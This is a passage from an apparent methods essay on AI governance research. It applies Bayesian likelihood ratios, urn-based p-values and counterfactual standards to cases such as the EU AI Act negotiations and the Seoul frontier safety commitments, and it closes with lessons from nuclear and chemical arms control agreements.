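| 10 | 10 | 91% | A sound twice as loud |
| 30 | 1,000 | 99.9% | The step from a quiet bedroom to a conversation; their suggested level for decisive evidence |

One of their rules matters a great deal in AI governance, where much of the evidence comes from interested parties. It is to count as evidence that a source made a statement, not that the statement is true. Suppose a company says it rewrote its safety framework because of what it had learned. If it would say so 90% of the time when that was true, and 70% of the time when competition was the real reason, the statement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, or about 1 decibel.

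The other rule is to judge each piece of evidence given the pieces already counted. If an informant tells a researcher a story in December, and the researcher then finds the same story in a newspaper from May, the informant may have read the newspaper. The article is less surprising under either explanation, so its ratio should usually be closer to 1 than if the researcher had found it first.

### The four tests as pairs of ratios

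Each of the four tests has two likelihood ratios, one for finding the evidence and one for not finding it. The probabilities below are invented to match the pattern that defines each test.

| Test | Chance of finding it if the explanation is right | Chance if the rival is right | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 (2 dB) | 0.67 (−2 dB) |
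| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 (3 dB) | 0.10 (−10 dB) |
| Smoking-gun | 20% | 1% | 20 (13 dB) | 0.81 (−1 dB) |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 95 (20 dB) | 0.05 (−13 dB) |

Failing a strict hoop test puts a zero in the calculation, and no later evidence can make the explanation more probable, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. A researcher who may have overlooked the evidence should therefore use a small probability instead.

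Fairfield and Charman think the four labels are unnecessary because evidence differs in degree, not in type. They point out that Andrew Bennett illustrated a smoking-gun test with probabilities of 20% and 5%. That is a ratio of 4, or 6 decibels, which is noticeable but far from decisive. Two researchers can both report a smoking gun when one's evidence is a hundred times stronger than the other's.

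### Illustrative numbers for the EU's deal

The evidence on the EU's rules for general-purpose AI left open whether France and Germany opposed binding rules in November 2023 because Mistral and Aleph Alpha had lobbied them or because they feared falling behind the United States. Suppose for now that exactly one of these was the cause. The percentages below are illustrative rather than measured, and another reader could reasonably choose others.

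| Observation | Chance if lobbying | Chance if fear | Ratio | Running odds on lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German ministers went through Aleph Alpha's objections one by one | 60% | 15% | 4 | 4 to 1 |
| The Council had accepted some duties eleven months earlier | 80% | 40% | 2 | 8 to 1 |
| Italy joined France and Germany without a comparable developer | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 4 to 1 |
| Negotiators made the compute threshold ten times lower at the end | 30% | 10% | 3 | 12 to 1 |

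The Council's earlier agreement supports the lobbying explanation because governments were already worried about American companies in 2022 and accepted duties anyway. Italy is evidence against it. The ratio for the compute threshold is the most debatable. Even the lower threshold covered so few models that governments protecting their own startups could easily accept it, while governments worried about Europe's future models had more reason to resist.

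The four ratios multiply to 12, so if we start from even odds, lobbying is 92% likely. This finding is less firm than it looks because it depends on our assumptions.

| Assumption | Odds on lobbying | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Even prior odds, four independent observations | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| The Council's agreement only repeats what the ministers' discussion showed | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Prior odds of 1 to 4, four independent observations | 3 to 1 | 75% |
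| Prior odds of 1 to 4, and the agreement is a repeat | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| The same, with Mistral's defeats counted at 0.5 | 0.75 to 1 | 43% |

The two observations may overlap. One reason to give the ministers' discussion a ratio of 4 is that ministers who already opposed strict rules would have had little need to go through the objections. If that is the only reason, the Council's 2022 agreement just shows again that the opposition was new, and its ratio falls to 1.

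The last row adds Mistral's defeats on binding duties and training data, which the first table left out. One could argue that these defeats fit both explanations equally badly and set their ratio at 1, which is implicit in the 92% figure, or that they count against the lobbying explanation by two to one. When a study gives numbers for only some of its evidence, readers should check which explanation the rest would favor.

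Researchers can use the same arithmetic to decide what to look for next. A German ministry paper from spring 2023 that already opposed strict rules would be more likely under the fear explanation, say 50% against 5%. Finding it would cut the odds from 12 to 1 down to 1.2 to 1, a larger change than any in the table's first three rows, so a researcher with a limited budget should request that paper before arranging another interview about the summer's meetings.

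### Chile's tax reform, recalculated

*Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research* (Fairfield and Charman 2017) gives the fullest worked example, a reanalysis of one of Fairfield's own case studies. In 2005 Chile's right-wing opposition, which had a majority in the Senate, voted to abolish a tax break for shareholders among the richest 0.5%. The opposition's presidential candidate had been blaming the government for inequality, and President Lagos had publicly challenged him to help end the tax break. Fairfield explained the vote by arguing that this "equity appeal" made opposing the reform too politically damaging in an election year.

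Fairfield and Charman compared the equity appeal with three rival explanations. Chile's stable institutions might have encouraged the parties to cooperate. The right might have been following the interests of the median voter. Or the right's wealthy supporters might have stopped caring about the tax break because fewer shares still qualified for it. The table gives the weight of each piece of evidence in favour of the equity appeal, in decibels.

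| Evidence | Against institutions | Against median voter | Against wealthy supporters' interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right had blocked the same reform several times before | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Government informants credited the president's challenge | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Earlier talks with business had failed | 26 | 26 | 30 |
| An adviser said right-wing legislators feared losing votes | 30 | 0 | 30 |
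| A right-leaning newspaper reported that the candidate's advisers saw a "trap" | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| A right-wing deputy said the party gave way to protect its candidate | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| Total | 156 | 115 | 133 |

The weakest total, 115 decibels, is a ratio of about 300 billion to one. Even when Fairfield and Charman gave the explanation a prior probability of 0.0003%, to represent a very sceptical reader, it ended up almost certain. When they made the large ratios fifty times smaller, a sceptic would still have needed prior odds of about 10,000 to 1 against the equity appeal to remain undecided.

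The exercise also corrected Fairfield's earlier reading of the evidence. Her original study, which used the four tests, treated the government informants' statements as strong support and the right's earlier resistance as weak support. Testing each against specific rival explanations reversed that ranking. Officials would want to credit their own president whatever had happened, but years of resistance are very hard to explain if institutions produced the agreement, since the institutions hadn't changed.

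Some of the numbers are hard to accept. A weight of 30 decibels for the adviser's remark means that an adviser would be a thousand times less likely to mention votes if institutions had been the reason, yet politicians and their staff talk about votes all the time. The three right-wing sources may also have picked up the same story from one another. But if we count them as one observation, the total against the institutional explanation falls only from 156 to 96 decibels, so these doubts don't change the ranking.

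A missing explanation is a more serious threat. Fairfield and Charman assume that only one of the four mechanisms operated. If the president's challenge worked only because the tax break had already lost much of its value, most of the evidence in the table would look the same. The near-certainty applies only to the comparison among these four explanations. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that allowing for combinations of them would require a more complicated set.

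They also tested their own consistency by going through the same six pieces of evidence in a different order, which shouldn't affect the result. At first, the two results differed by several orders of magnitude for some explanations, so they adjusted both sets of numbers until the results matched. This was a useful way to find mistakes, but the final agreement is not independent confirmation, because they worked towards it.

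Fairfield and Charman acknowledge the main weakness, which is that in qualitative research "probabilities cannot be unambiguously specified". A physicist can calculate the probability of a reading from a theory of the instrument, but no theory gives the probability that a deputy will be candid in an interview. They warn that numbers may only hide the vagueness of words. Their appendix on this one reform is also longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered this reform and three other cases.

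### A p-value from an urn

The p-value that López and Bowers calculate from an urn needs no prior odds. If the researcher made n observations and x of them favour the theory, the urn holds x favourable pieces and x + 1 that fit the rival. The chance of drawing all the favourable ones is

p = C(x + 1, n − x) / C(2x + 1, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Two favourable observations out of two give 1/10, as before, and seven out of ten give 56/3,003, or 0.019.

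These figures are upper limits because a larger majority for the rival would make the same favourable draw rarer. With ten rival pieces in the urn instead of three, the p-value for two out of two drops from 0.10 to 0.015. López and Bowers chose the smallest majority to give the researcher's theory the least help. They also let a researcher give a very strong observation extra weight by adding rival pieces to the urn. For three favourable observations out of four, counting one of them double lowers the p-value from 0.11 to 0.07.

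To correct for sources that reveal evidence selectively, López and Bowers add a number, ω, for how much easier the favourable pieces are to find. The p-value for seven out of ten then becomes

p = 8ω⁵ / (3 + 40ω + 140ω² + 168ω³ + 70ω⁴ + 8ω⁵)

Suppose seven of ten documents about a delayed model release point to safety concerns. If such documents are as easy to find as the others (ω = 1), the p-value is 0.019. It rises to 0.05 if they are 1.58 times as easy to find, and to 0.10 if they are 2.34 times as easy. If the company is three times as willing to publish them, which is plausible for company sources, the p-value is 0.14.

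López and Bowers apply the method to a study of Uruguay by Cecilia Rossel, Florencia Antía and Pilar Manzi. From 2005, the left-wing government paid cash to poor families on condition that they attended school and health checks, but it hardly enforced the conditions until 2013. Rossel, Antía and Manzi attribute the change to fear of losing better-off voters who resented the payments. The main rival explanation is that officials had learned that enforcement worked. López and Bowers count seven of eight observations as favouring the electoral explanation, including President Mujica's public acknowledgement of pressure from the middle class. The eighth, the opposition's campaign against lax enforcement, fits both explanations. The p-value is at most 0.001, and favourable evidence would have to be 4.2 times as easy to find as unfavourable evidence for the p-value to reach 0.05.

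This result depends heavily on how the observations are sorted. Two of the seven are that officials defended the lax approach before the change and that the government held press conferences afterwards to advertise enforcement. A government that had changed its mind after learning something would probably have done both. Moving one of these observations to the rival explanation's side raises the p-value to 0.016, and moving both raises it to 0.12. The check for biased sources doesn't reveal this, because it varies only how easy the evidence was to find.

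The number of observations is also partly the researcher's choice. Two favourable interviews out of two give a p-value of 0.10. If the researcher instead counts two favourable statements from each interview, the result is four out of four and the p-value falls to 0.008, although the researcher has collected no new evidence.

Neutral evidence causes the opposite problem, because López and Bowers count any observation compatible with the rival explanation as favouring the rival. Three of the four EU observations above favour lobbying, which gives a p-value of 0.11. Adding two neutral observations, the timing of the concessions and the duties Mistral failed to stop, makes it three of six and raises the p-value to 0.57. Under Bayes' rule, an observation that fits both explanations equally well has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing. The urn is therefore safest when the set of observations is fixed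 before they are sorted and each independent source is counted once.

### Zaks's objections and the reply

Sherry Zaks has been the most persistent critic of the Bayesian approach. In *Updating Bayesian(s)*, Zaks (2020) grants that it offers a useful framework for research that moves back and forth between theory and evidence, but concludes that in its current state it "introduces more bias than it corrects for". Zaks objects that the approach requires mutually exclusive explanations, that its numbers are arbitrary, and that it takes effort to learn while few reviewers would notice its flaws.

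The requirement that explanations be mutually exclusive is awkward here because lobbying and fear could both have contributed, a possibility the calculation above ruled out by assumption. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield, 2021) defends the method against this objection by arguing that explanations can be mutually exclusive even when the causes they include overlap. "Lobbying alone", "fear alone" and "lobbying that worked only because governments were afraid" describe three different worlds, and we live in at most one of them.

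The reply is right in principle, and using it changes the EU result substantially. Suppose the combined explanation gives the same probabilities as lobbying alone, except that it gives Italy's position a probability of 50% instead of 30%. With equal priors, the combined explanation comes out at 61%, lobbying alone at 36% and fear alone at 3%. Without the combined explanation, lobbying alone was at 92%. The evidence also barely separates the two leading explanations, since they differ on only one observation. Researchers can always define mutually exclusive explanations, but they may have no evidence to distinguish them.

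Zaks later tried the method on an invented murder with two suspects and three clues: a sighting of one suspect's car, the other's restaurant receipt and a voicemail. Starting from equal priors, the calculation gave a 92% probability that the two had conspired, although no evidence linked them to each other or to the killing itself. The arithmetic was correct, but the result meant only that conspiracy fitted the clues better than the other two explanations, both of which were poor. Our 92% for lobbying has the same weakness, because no document shows a minister changing position at a developer's request.

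The objection that the numbers are arbitrary is also partly right, and Fairfield and Charman concede that they are partly subjective. But a researcher who writes that the evidence "strongly suggests" lobbying has made the same judgments without showing them, so dropping the numbers doesn't remove the arbitrariness. Showing the numbers lets a critic dispute the ratio of 3 for the compute threshold and recalculate the rest.

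Zaks also doubted that the order of the evidence is irrelevant. The order does not matter mathematically, and Bennett and his co-authors are right to treat a result that changes with it as a mistake. But people who judge probabilities tend to be swayed by what they saw first, and the discrepancies in the Chilean exercise show that careful authors make this mistake too. Any calculation that a conclusion depends on is therefore worth repeating with the evidence in a different order.

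The hardest objection to answer is that the method takes too much effort. Fairfield and Charman report that a day or two of workshops wasn't enough to teach it, and that people's reasoning may get worse before it improves. Peer reviewers who know a great deal about AI legislation may never have estimated a likelihood ratio. Most studies can get most of the benefit by estimating ratios for the two or three most important observations and arguing the rest in words.

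### Combining several cases

Bayes' rule can also connect evidence within a case to patterns across cases. Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs developed a model for this in 2015, and *Bayesian Answers*, a chapter of their book *Integrated Inferences*, applies the same updating to correlations and to process tracing. In the 2015 model, every case belongs to one of four hidden types. In the first type, the suspected cause produces the outcome, and in the second, it prevents the outcome. In the other two, the cause makes no difference, because the outcome would happen either way or would never happen.

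If an endorsed bill passed, either the endorsement made the difference or the bill would have passed anyway. The pass rates of 60% and 40% in the example of random endorsements give prior odds of 1 to 2 that the endorsement mattered. Suppose a researcher then finds an email in which the governor's aide treats the endorsement as a reason to sign. If such an email would turn up for 80% of bills where the endorsement mattered and 10% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 8. The posterior odds are then 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

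Evidence from individual cases can then improve the estimate for the rest. If the endorsement mattered for a third of the bills, researchers should find such emails for about 33% of all the bills. If they search the files on twelve bills and find emails for six, the endorsement probably mattered for closer to (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or 57%, of the bills. That raises the prior for the next endorsed bill, even if its files are closed.

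Frontier AI laws are too few and too similar for this to work on them alone. Broader classes, such as all technology bills on which companies took a position, could supply the starting odds if endorsements work in roughly the same way there. Fairfield and Charman think the difficulty of using hidden types outweighs the benefit when the aim is to explain a single case, and prefer to compare explanations directly.

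### When numbers help and when they mislead

Fairfield and Charman expect calculation to add little when all the evidence is weak, or when it all strongly favours one explanation, since readers can see that for themselves. Calculation is most tempting when the evidence is mixed, because it helps a researcher keep track of which explanation each piece supports. It is also most dangerous then, because small changes in the ratios can reverse the conclusion.

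They see more value in finding out why scholars disagree. Suppose one researcher thinks Anthropic's endorsement explains the signing of SB 53, and another thinks the expert report does. If both write down their prior odds and likelihood ratios, they may find they agree on everything except how likely Newsom's staff would have been to cite the report as cover for a decision they had already made. They can then look for drafts of the signing message instead of repeating their arguments about lobbying.

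The false precision comes mostly from reporting a single figure. "Between roughly even and 12:1 in favour of lobbying" describes the EU calculation better than "92%", though it leaves out the combined explanation. Readers can run a similar check on a published study by halving every ratio that favours the author's theory. For the EU deal, this cuts the odds from 12:1 to 1.5:1, so the evidence favours lobbying over fear slightly at most. In the Chilean study, halving all six ratios takes 18 decibels off a total of at least 115 and doesn't change the ranking of the four explanations.

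## Asking what would have happened without the Seoul commitments

Likelihood ratios compare explanations of what happened, but under the counterfactual definition of a cause, a causal claim is also a claim about what would have happened without the cause. If the 2024 AI summit in Seoul caused companies to publish safety frameworks, without it some of those frameworks would not exist or would have come later. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that researchers who can't run experiments have only two ways to support a causal claim. They can look for real cases in which the cause was absent, or imagine the case they are studying without the cause and argue about what would have followed.

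A researcher with a single case cannot estimate a cause's effect without adding more cases, real or imagined. Statisticians calculate degrees of freedom as the number of cases minus the number of suspected causes minus one, and no estimate is possible when the result is negative. One summit and one suspected cause give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

Comparisons between real cases also depend on a counterfactual. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments and are not on METR's list of companies with frameworks, while twelve of the twenty signatories are on it. To read that gap as the effect of signing, we have to assume that the signatories would have behaved like Alibaba and DeepSeek if they hadn't signed. Fearon shows that every regression on non-experimental data needs an assumption like this. The assumption is doubtful here because companies chose whether to sign, and those already willing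 to publish a framework had the least reason to refuse.

### Sixteen signatures and nine new frameworks

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in May 2024, and four more signed later. The August 2024 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the main promises. The companies would assess the risks of their frontier models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they would keep risks below them. They would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds. They also promised to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025.

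| | On METR's list, with date of first framework | Not on METR's list |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen original signatories | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024), Naver (mid-2024), Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (early 2025) | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Four later signatories | Magic (mid-2024), NVIDIA (early 2025) | 01.AI, MiniMax |

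The March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine policies beyond the three that existed before the summit, but this count does not show that the summit produced those nine. Stelling and colleagues write in their abstract that twelve companies published frameworks "following" the summit, although three of the twelve did so before it.

Subtracting three from twelve compares March 2025 with May 2024, when the comparison should be with March 2025 in a world without the commitments:

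effect = 12 − (frameworks that would have existed by March 2025 without the commitments)

The commitments led nine companies to publish frameworks only if none of them would have done so in those ten months anyway. Two companies had followed Anthropic in the eight months before the summit. At that pace, two or three more would have published by March 2025 without the commitments, and the effect would be six or seven companies. The pace might have slowed, since the keenest companies went first, or quickened as the companies without a framework began to stand out.

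The number of frameworks that appeared after the summit also depends on which documents count. METR notes that IBM and Samsung published similar documents in response to the commitments, but leaves them out of the twelve. If they are included, the number is eleven.

### What makes a counterfactual a good one

Researchers need criteria for deciding which imagined pasts to take seriously. Tetlock and Belkin (2020, first published 1996) proposed a set. *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy 2015) revised and extended it to the eight below.

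| Standard | What it requires | Applied to Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | State what changes, and which outcome changes as a result | The companies fail to agree on a text; the outcome is the number of frameworks in March 2025 |
| Minimal rewrite | Change as little history as possible | The summit takes place, and ministers sign their own statement |
| Cotenability | Rely only on facts that could have stayed the same after the change | The EU AI Act and California's SB 1047 proceed as they did |
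| Established knowledge | Support each step with patterns seen in real cases | How often companies keep voluntary promises |
| Historical accuracy | Start from conditions that match the record | What each company had planned by May 2024 |
| Temporal proximity | Keep the chain to the outcome short | Ten months, and one decision per company |
| Redirection | Check whether something else would have restored the original course | A later summit, or a law |
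| Comparison | Test it against the opposite counterfactual | The companies would have published anyway |

It is hard to state a counterfactual clearly. Levy's example is the claim that the First World War would not have happened without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. "Without the assassination" could mean that the gunman missed, that he missed the archduke but killed his wife, or that nobody tried, and Austria might have responded differently to each. "Without Seoul" is just as vague. Google DeepMind published its framework on May 17, 2024, four days before the summit opened, and may have wanted something to show there. If the summit had never taken place, Google might not have published its framework, or might have published it later. If only the companies' text had fallen through in the final days, Google would still have published its framework, and the count of three frameworks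 before the summit is the right starting point.

The second version also changes less of what happened. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Gulf, South Korea and China could easily have failed to agree on a text. Removing the summit would also remove the ministers' statement, which the European Union, the United States and 26 other countries signed, and any pressure it put on companies.

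A small change to history may not change the outcome. A few different ballots in Florida could have made Al Gore president in 2003, but Levy reports a detailed study by Frank Harvey, who concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war in Iraq as well. Harvey examined the beliefs of Gore and his likely advisers, which few participants in the debate over George W. Bush's role had thought relevant. The corresponding evidence for Seoul would show what each company intended to do before anyone asked it to sign.

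The philosopher Nelson Goodman called facts "cotenable" if they could still have held had the imagined change occurred. The standard example of an assumption that fails this test comes from Robert Fogel's study of how the American economy would have grown without railroads, which assumed that inventors would have developed the car sooner to fill the gap. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country able to build cars would also have been able to build railroads, so Fogel's two assumptions contradict each other.

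Fearon adds that a critic of a causal claim has to show that removing the cause would have changed something else that affects the outcome. He expects small causes, such as a particular policy decision, to withstand this objection more easily than large ones, such as nationalism. Critics often argue instead that the cause had to occur, but that doesn't make it any less of a cause.

An event can pass the counterfactual test and still not be a cause worth naming. Fearon discusses Pascal's remark that history would have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter. Similarly, nobody would have written a frontier safety framework if engineers had never invented the neural network, but that invention made frameworks no more likely than many other outcomes. One of Fearon's solutions is to require that a cause make the actual outcome more likely than the alternatives. The Seoul commitments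 meet at least this requirement, because the companies promised to write frameworks.

### March 2025 without the commitments

The dates are the best evidence that the commitments mattered. Of the nine companies that published after the summit, seven did so in the first months of 2025. If each had been equally likely to publish in any of the ten months from June 2024 to March 2025, the chance of at least seven publishing in the last three would be about 0.4%. Two of the documents also suggest that companies were working to a deadline. The file name of Amazon's framework includes "2-7-final-2-9", which looks like two dates just before the Paris summit. xAI published a document labelled a draft, as a company might if it had to publish by a set date.

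A deadline explains when companies published better than why they did. Seven companies that had each planned to publish sometime in 2025 would also have published close together once they shared a due date. METR observes that Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks emphasise risks specific to their own fields and don't focus only on catastrophes. This is slight evidence that the commitments prompted those two companies to publish, because a company that had come to worry about catastrophic risk on its own would probably have written about little else.

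Companies' statements from before the summit are mixed evidence on whether they would have written safety frameworks without the Seoul commitments. In October 2023 the UK government asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were among those that did. The three were therefore willing to write publicly about safety when a government asked, but none had produced a framework by the Seoul summit seven months later, so willingness alone had not led them to write one.

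Signing was not enough to make a company publish a framework either. Eight of the twenty signatories are missing from METR's list, or six if IBM's and Samsung's documents count. Of the seventeen signatories that had no framework when the summit opened, between nine and eleven had published something by March 2025. The commitments may still have helped.

A company that published a framework without signing the commitments would be a useful contrasting case, because its framework couldn't be an effect of its own promise. Magic, a small coding company, comes closest. METR's August 2024 edition cites Magic's policy but still counts sixteen signatories, and Magic was not one of them. Magic seems to have published first and signed later, when signing required little more of it. It might still have been reacting to the summit, because a young company could want to look as responsible as the sixteen.

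Companies also had laws to consider. The EU's member states gave the AI Act their final approval on May 21, 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, and a first draft of the Act's code of practice followed that November. According to Stelling and colleagues, the code requires signatories to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. A company preparing only for the code would have needed a document for the regulator but would have had no reason to publish it in February 2025. In the United States, SB 1047 would have required developers to publish their safety protocols, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. If American rules had been the main motive, companies should have published their frameworks before the veto or not at all, but seven of the nine came out months after it.

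We can use this evidence to estimate roughly how likely each company would have been to publish by March 2025 without the commitments. The percentages are illustrative.

| Company | Low estimate | High estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 50% | 90% | Published before it signed |
| Naver | 10% | 40% | Published quickly, but its home country hosted the summit |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | 20% each | 50% each | Had described their policies in 2023, but wrote no framework then |
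| Cohere, G42, NVIDIA, xAI | 5% each | 25% each | Little sign of earlier plans |
| Expected number of frameworks | 1.4 | 3.8 | |

Without the commitments, we would expect companies to have published between one and four of the nine frameworks. The commitments account for the other five to eight, which is most of them but probably not all. The estimate based on the earlier pace of publication, six or seven, falls within that range. A little new evidence could shift the range. A planning document from the spring of 2024 showing that Microsoft had already scheduled a framework would raise its chance of publishing without the commitments to nearly 100%.

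### A later date gives a different answer

The estimate holds only for March 2025. By January 2026, California's SB 53 required the largest developers to publish frameworks, so companies such as Meta and Microsoft might have had one by then even without the commitments. In that case, the commitments brought their frameworks forward by less than a year. A researcher who finds this should report the effect in months, because it would be misleading to say either that the commitments caused the frameworks or that they made no difference.

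Levy calls this kind of event a redirecting counterfactual, because it returns history to its earlier path. His example is the 1965 attack on the American base at Pleiku, which many people treat as a cause of the escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon have come along. Similarly, the Paris summit could have produced a promise on safety frameworks if Seoul had not, especially since the British government would have had good reason to try again. But France put more emphasis on investment than on safety, and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement, so a similar promise there seems less likely than not.

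Without the Seoul commitments, SB 53 might have had different requirements or met more opposition. It requires companies to publish a kind of document that many of them had already published, which made it hard for them to call the requirement impractical. We therefore can't assume that the law would have been the same when we ask what would have happened without the commitments.

These doubts compound when a counterfactual has several steps. Suppose someone argues that without the commitments few companies would have written frameworks, that California's drafters would then have had no model, and that SB 53 would have failed. If each step has a 60% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only about a 22% chance (0.6³) of holding, even though each step is more likely than not.

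### The AI Act if ChatGPT had come a year later

Accounts of the EU's rules on general-purpose AI often imply that ChatGPT made them much stricter. This raises the question of what the AI Act would look like if OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2023 instead of November 2022. The scenario requires only a small change to history, since a single company chose the release date and could have waited.

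The counterfactual of a later ChatGPT release fails on cotenability, because we can't assume that Mistral and the argument over foundation models would still have arrived on time. By November 2023, the release had already influenced much of what went into the negotiations. Parliament had written its section on foundation models, and investors had backed Mistral, which was founded five months after ChatGPT came out. Without a national developer to protect, France might not have opposed binding rules that autumn.

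Redirection is another problem, because Google and Anthropic already had chatbots in 2022 and either might have released one first. The outcome is also vague, since "the AI Act" could refer to whether the Act covers general-purpose models, how strictly it regulates them, or when it passed.

If these points are left open, the same starting change supports opposite conclusions equally well. Without the alarm over ChatGPT, the Act might have kept only the limited duties that the Council accepted in December 2022. Or ChatGPT might have appeared about a week before the final negotiating session and frightened governments into much stricter rules.

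A narrower counterfactual would be usable. Suppose OpenAI had released ChatGPT in July 2023, a month after Parliament adopted its text, and no rival had released a similar product first. Would that text have contained a separate category for foundation models? Only one main step separates the change from the outcome, and Parliament's drafts and amendments from before ChatGPT's actual release on November 30, 2022 would show whether members were already working on such a category.

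### Hindsight, convenient turning points and the lack of a test

The historian E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as a parlour game. According to Levy, critics like Carr object that historians choose the turning point arbitrarily, speculate about what would have followed and reach conclusions that suit what they already believed. Levy accepts that these dangers are real, and the standards deal with some of them better than others.

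Hindsight can distort a researcher's judgment as well as an interviewee's memory. Now that twelve companies have published frameworks, publication can look inevitable, which makes the commitments seem less important than they were. Levy cites evidence that working through alternative outcomes somewhat reduces this bias. A researcher can reduce it further by estimating each company's chances of publishing only from documents dated before May 2024, or by getting the estimates from someone who doesn't know which companies later published. The percentages in the table above were estimated without either safeguard.

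**The choice of turning point.** The British and South Korean governments have reason to credit their summit, companies their own foresight, and METR the concept it introduced in 2023. The standards don't settle which of these mattered most, but they apply equally to each. Fearon points out that a researcher needs at least two imagined worlds to say that one cause mattered more than another. Ranking the Seoul commitments above the AI Act takes one world with the commitments and no Act, and another with the Act and no commitments. The world without the Act is much harder to construct, because removing the Act would undo three years of European politics. The ranking is therefore less certain than the estimate for the commitments alone.

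We can't observe what would have happened without the Seoul commitments, and careful scholars do reach opposite conclusions about counterfactuals. On the First World War, for example, Richard Ned Lebow has argued that if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had lived, growing Russian power would have pushed Germany into a defensive strategy by 1917 and made war less likely. Levy replies that German leaders would have foreseen that shift and had even more reason to fight before it happened. Comparing the two arguments step by step shows that they disagree about how German leaders would have reacted to Russia's growth, but it doesn't prove either of them right.

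Researchers can still test some of a counterfactual's assumptions against evidence. The estimate for Seoul assumes that companies are more likely to publish when they have promised to do so by a certain date. A researcher could check that claim against other voluntary promises by technology companies, with and without deadlines. Researchers could also check the estimates for individual companies, because Amazon, Meta and Microsoft must have records of when somebody first proposed a framework and the reason they gave.

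## Learning from past agreements on other technologies

The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and no binding international agreement yet limits how capable an AI model may be or how a company may train it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI binds the states that ratify it, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Researchers who want to know what would make limits on capability or training hold therefore have no AI cases to study. Most study agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons instead, which governments have been making and breaking for decades.

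### Mechanisms and scope conditions

A finding about agreements on another technology applies to AI only if the mechanism behind it would also operate for AI. That depends on the finding's scope conditions, the circumstances within which it holds. Arguments for borrowing from past agreements usually start from similarities between the technologies. Like nuclear technology, AI has civilian and military uses, could do enormous harm and is an object of rivalry between great powers. These similarities do not show that what worked for nuclear technology will work for AI.

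Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes specialised plants. Inspectors measure the material at declared sites and compare it with the records, and a government that expects to be caught has a reason not to cheat. The horror of nuclear weapons may make governments want inspections, but it doesn't help inspectors detect diversion. Detection requires a scarce input, a way to measure it and access to the sites, and deterrence also requires a penalty.

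To check whether a finding transfers, a researcher can:

1. write it as a chain of steps, as in process tracing
2. list what each step needs
3. check whether AI supplies each of those things
4. look for anything in AI that would break the chain and had no equivalent in the original case

In the third step of the IAEA comparison, advanced chips might take the place of uranium as the scarce input. A problem arises in the fourth step because anyone who obtains a trained model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) can copy them almost for free.

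Averages across past agreements can hide these conditions. Suppose inspections raise compliance by 40 percentage points where inspectors can count a physical object, and by 5 points where they can't. If nine in ten past agreements covered countable objects, the average effect is

0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 5 = 36.5 points

That average describes no AI agreement. An agreement that limited chips might gain close to 40 points, while one that limited what software may do might gain close to 5. If no past agreement had covered anything like software, the researcher couldn't estimate the figure for software from the cases and would have only an argument about the mechanism.

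### Three studies of the precedents

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that use nuclear history or theory to draw lessons for AI, found by searching academic databases and the web. They cover the early governance of a transformative technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Some are detailed histories of a single treaty, while others mention nuclear precedent mainly to frame a proposal.

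Hatz left out works that made no recommendation for AI or did not engage enough with a nuclear case. These criteria could easily have excluded a study concluding that nuclear history has little to offer. This is a minor problem for describing how scholars use the analogy, but it weakens Hatz's conclusion that the analogy's "scholarly utility is clear".

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) carried out a structured, focused comparison by asking about the purpose, core powers, governance and non-compliance of five arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, and the Biological Weapons Convention. The lessons they draw include the need for verification, rules that can keep up with technology, and rewards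 for states that join. But their questions did not cover whether each agreement achieved its purpose.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, count an agreement as successful when it restrains what states develop, produce, deploy or use. Their cases run from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties and include failures, such as early twentieth-century limits on submarine warfare and on bombing cities, which collapsed because armed forces found them impractical in war. By contrast, the ban on permanently blinding lasers has held.

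Scharre and Lamberth explain the difference by desirability and feasibility. Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against how horrible or destabilising states think it is. Feasibility depends on whether the limit is clear, whether states can comply with it, whether they can verify each other's compliance, and how many of them have to agree. The framework builds on lists of criteria by two legal scholars, Sean Watts (six criteria) and Rebecca Crootof (eight), who both rank a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor.

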